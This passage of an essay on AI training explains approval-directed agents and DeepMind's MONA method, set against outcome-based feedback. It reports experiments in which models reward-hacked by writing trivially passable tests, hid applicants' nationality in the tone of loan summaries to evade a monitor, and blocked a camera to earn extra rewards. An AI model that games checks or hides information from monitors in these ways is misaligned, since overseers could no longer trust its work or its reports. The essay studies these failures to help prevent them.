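One reasonable reply to Cotra's argument is that a longer wait gives a deception more chances to fail. Some facts are also hard to fake however long the wait, since a 4K television is still 4K after 60 days. Hiding every trace would take extraordinary skill, and a company that loses money because of a slip has a reason to look for the cause. But the quickest fix is to train the model not to repeat that particular slip, which is how the ratchet works. Cotra's argument is a prediction about systems that understand their own training, and in 2022 Cotra thought existing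 models were too limited for experiments to settle it.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Cotra suggests, among other alternatives, telling human judges to reward honest procedures instead of good results. Paul Christiano proposed a related design in 2014, the *approval-directed agent*. Before acting, it estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each option after long thought, and takes the option with the highest expected rating. The intuition, according to *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, is that such an agent wouldn't lie to its overseer because the overseer wouldn't want it to. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm, because an overseer who rates actions carelessly would get a careless assistant rather than one that works hard towards the wrong goal.

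The ratings still have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the agent can drive across a bridge or take a detour. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. To prevent this, the overseer has to rate driving onto a collapsing bridge far below taking a needless detour.

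Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method works like this:

1. The developer divides a task into steps, such as single messages or an hour of work.
2. The system takes a step, which may earn an immediate reward rᴵ.
3. The overseer forecasts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to, and gives an approval reward rᴬ.
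4. Training makes steps with a high total of rᴵ + rᴬ more likely. Rewards from later steps don't count.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action gets credit for all the rewards that follow:

ordinary training: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], summed over later steps j

MONA: rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Approving actions in advance and rewarding results can both produce a system that takes future consequences into account. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, distinguish between foresight that comes from the training algorithm and foresight that comes from the person giving the reward, which is the only kind the MONA method keeps.

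Suppose a shop's chatbot can open a conversation in two ways, and its later reward comes from a customer survey after two months. The numbers are invented:

| First message | Approval | Later survey reward | Total under ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to fill in the survey for the customer | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Asks whether the customer needs 8K | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training favours the offer because it lets the chatbot award itself five stars. MONA favours the question, which scores 0.5 to the offer's 0.3. The overseer only has to find the offer less useful than the question, even if they don't suspect fraud.

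*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to set up a hack for later steps; a system can still gain by fooling the overseer about the current step. If a customer did hand over the survey, filling it in with five stars would be a single-step hack, and MONA would reward it unless the overseer objected. A system could also set up a later hack by accident, or because it has acquired long-term goals of its own.

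### How MONA did in tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings. In the two that used language models, both methods had the same rewards, so they differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the test cases for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, so they were trivial to pass. With MONA, it got less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

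The interviewer in Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked why MONA didn't lead to easy tests too, since an easy test can be just as correct as a hard one. Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, thought the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone. So MONA's success here may have depended on the overseer's bias towards thorough tests.

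In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality, yet the monitor penalised almost nothing, because the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but warned that an English applicant with the same figures had "very little disposable income". With MONA, accuracy stayed near 70%, and changing the applicant's nationality made no difference.

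The penalty doesn't explain the hidden signals. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid that information. Their follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality.

The third setting was a small grid in which a program gets a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so a program that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and get two rewards. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the team's published data for a neural network version. The program cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA training, which produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. The team also started one run with a program that already cheated, and MONA training removed the cheating.

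These results show that the mechanism works when approval is good. In the grid, the approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which a developer with a new problem wouldn't have. Heath replaced it with two models that learned to predict intended behaviour and cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. In the best run the program never cheated, but it did what it was supposed to in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained it for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. A program that seldom completes the task has few chances to cheat, so this run is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

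### How much may the overseer know about outcomes?

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the system continues | Rules out steps whose value the overseer can't see |
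| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The forecast may count on a hack without revealing it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The system can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The system finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The system finishes the task in the real world | The same as ordinary training |

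They tested something close to the fourth option on the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, read each summary and made the decision, and whether the summary was approved depended on the result. The hidden signals returned because a summary with the right tone led the frozen copy to the higher-reward decision.

Farquhar and colleagues present this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including RLHS, the method that trained shop chatbots on simulated outcomes. RLHS resembles the fourth option, since the customer acts on the chatbot's advice before a simulator determines the result. But the loan experiment rewarded decisions based on nationality as successes, whereas in the shop, a product that met the customer's requirement was better for the customer. The loan experiment therefore shows that a wrong measure of success can lead to hacking, but not that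 judging outcomes always does.

### What the overseer can't foresee

In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning this "Move 37", because no overseer could have foreseen its value. Filan is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Judging an idea is often easier than having it, so a system might far surpass its overseer and still have its actions approved.

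If the approval equals the reward an expert would expect to earn by taking over after each step, MONA's policy provably earns at least as much as the expert. Nobody knows how much more it would earn in practice. Filan suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's evaluations as the approval, then measuring how much better it plays than the amateur. Go suits this test because its rules determine who won.

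Approving actions in advance also brings back the forecasting errors that hindsight ratings remove. In Filan's retelling of an objection Richard Ngo made in 2020, an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a finished book that sells well, and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. The danger comes from an overseer who can predict that a plan will succeed but not how. An overseer who foresaw neither the sales nor the propaganda would have no special reason to approve, and one who foresaw both would object. Lindner thought that someone who imagines the future step by step was unlikely to foresee the success without seeing how it would happen, but agreed that a prediction market could.

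In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because monitoring was probably enough, unless a developer couldn't tolerate even rare hidden failures.

### Where the two sides disagree

The first disagreement is over who should approve the actions. If the customer does, advance approval amounts to an immediate rating, and a false promise of 8K still earns five stars. Ordinary RLHF on single replies already resembles MONA in this respect, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix flattery. An independent overseer with the product table could reject the false promise immediately, but may be no better than the customer at predicting how career advice will turn out.

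People often describe the second disagreement as *process supervision*, which scores steps, versus *outcome supervision*, which scores results. In the discussion of *MONA* on the website LessWrong, a member of the team distinguishes this from the question of whether later rewards affect earlier steps. In the loan experiment, ordinary training included a score for the summary and still led to hacking, because the summary was also rewarded for the final decision. A developer can also judge a single piece of advice by its result without rewarding anything earlier. RLHS, which judges a conversation as a whole, would be less exposed to long schemes than a system rewarded over months of contact with the same customer.

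The two sides also disagree about how easily a system can fake an outcome. Supporters of hindsight can point to the delivered television, which no conversation can change, while supporters of approval are thinking of systems that could alter the survey, the records or the customer.

### Letting results teach the overseer

Some designs combine approval with information about results. The simplest shows the overseer the immediate effect of an action, such as the next screen after a click, before they judge it, which catches careless errors. Another counts real rewards for the next few steps and uses approval for everything after that. In the camera game, counting rewards over more steps generally improved performance but also made cheating more likely. When approval was noisy, the system still performed well without cheating for some range of intermediate step counts.

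A more ambitious design trains the overseer on results and the system only on the overseer's approval. Suppose an overseer approves when a chatbot recommends a brand of television, and two months later customers report that the televisions break. The overseer learns to forecast worse results for that brand, and the chatbot then trains on the new forecasts.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed a similar scheme in which a weaker, more trusted model learns from results, while a stronger one is trained only on the weaker model's approval. The objection was that a weaker model trained hard enough to maximise results will learn to approve whatever maximises them, including hacks. The recommender that Carroll and colleagues analysed could learn to plan ahead in a similar way.

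As a safeguard, a person could review each lesson before the overseer learns it. Anyone can understand "This brand breaks", but "Customers are happier when the chatbot fills in their survey" should prompt an investigation. Review takes time, though, and the reviewers would have hindsight bias and outcome bias. A developer could also keep some results out of training and use them only to check whether the approved behaviour turned out well.

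### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could use the shop to test the two views by training chatbots on immediate ratings, hindsight ratings, an independent overseer's approval, and approval from an overseer who learns from results. They would vary how much the overseer knows about the products and whether the chatbot can interfere with the later rating, then measure true utility separately.

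If the case for hindsight is right, hindsight ratings should do best when the overseer knows little and the chatbot can't interfere. If the case for approval is right, hindsight ratings should do worse than approval once the chatbot can interfere, even when the overseer doesn't know about it. The case for approval would be weaker if chatbots seldom learned to interfere, or if overseers approved the steps that made interference possible. Researchers would need to repeat the test with stronger models, because a weak one may never discover how to interfere.
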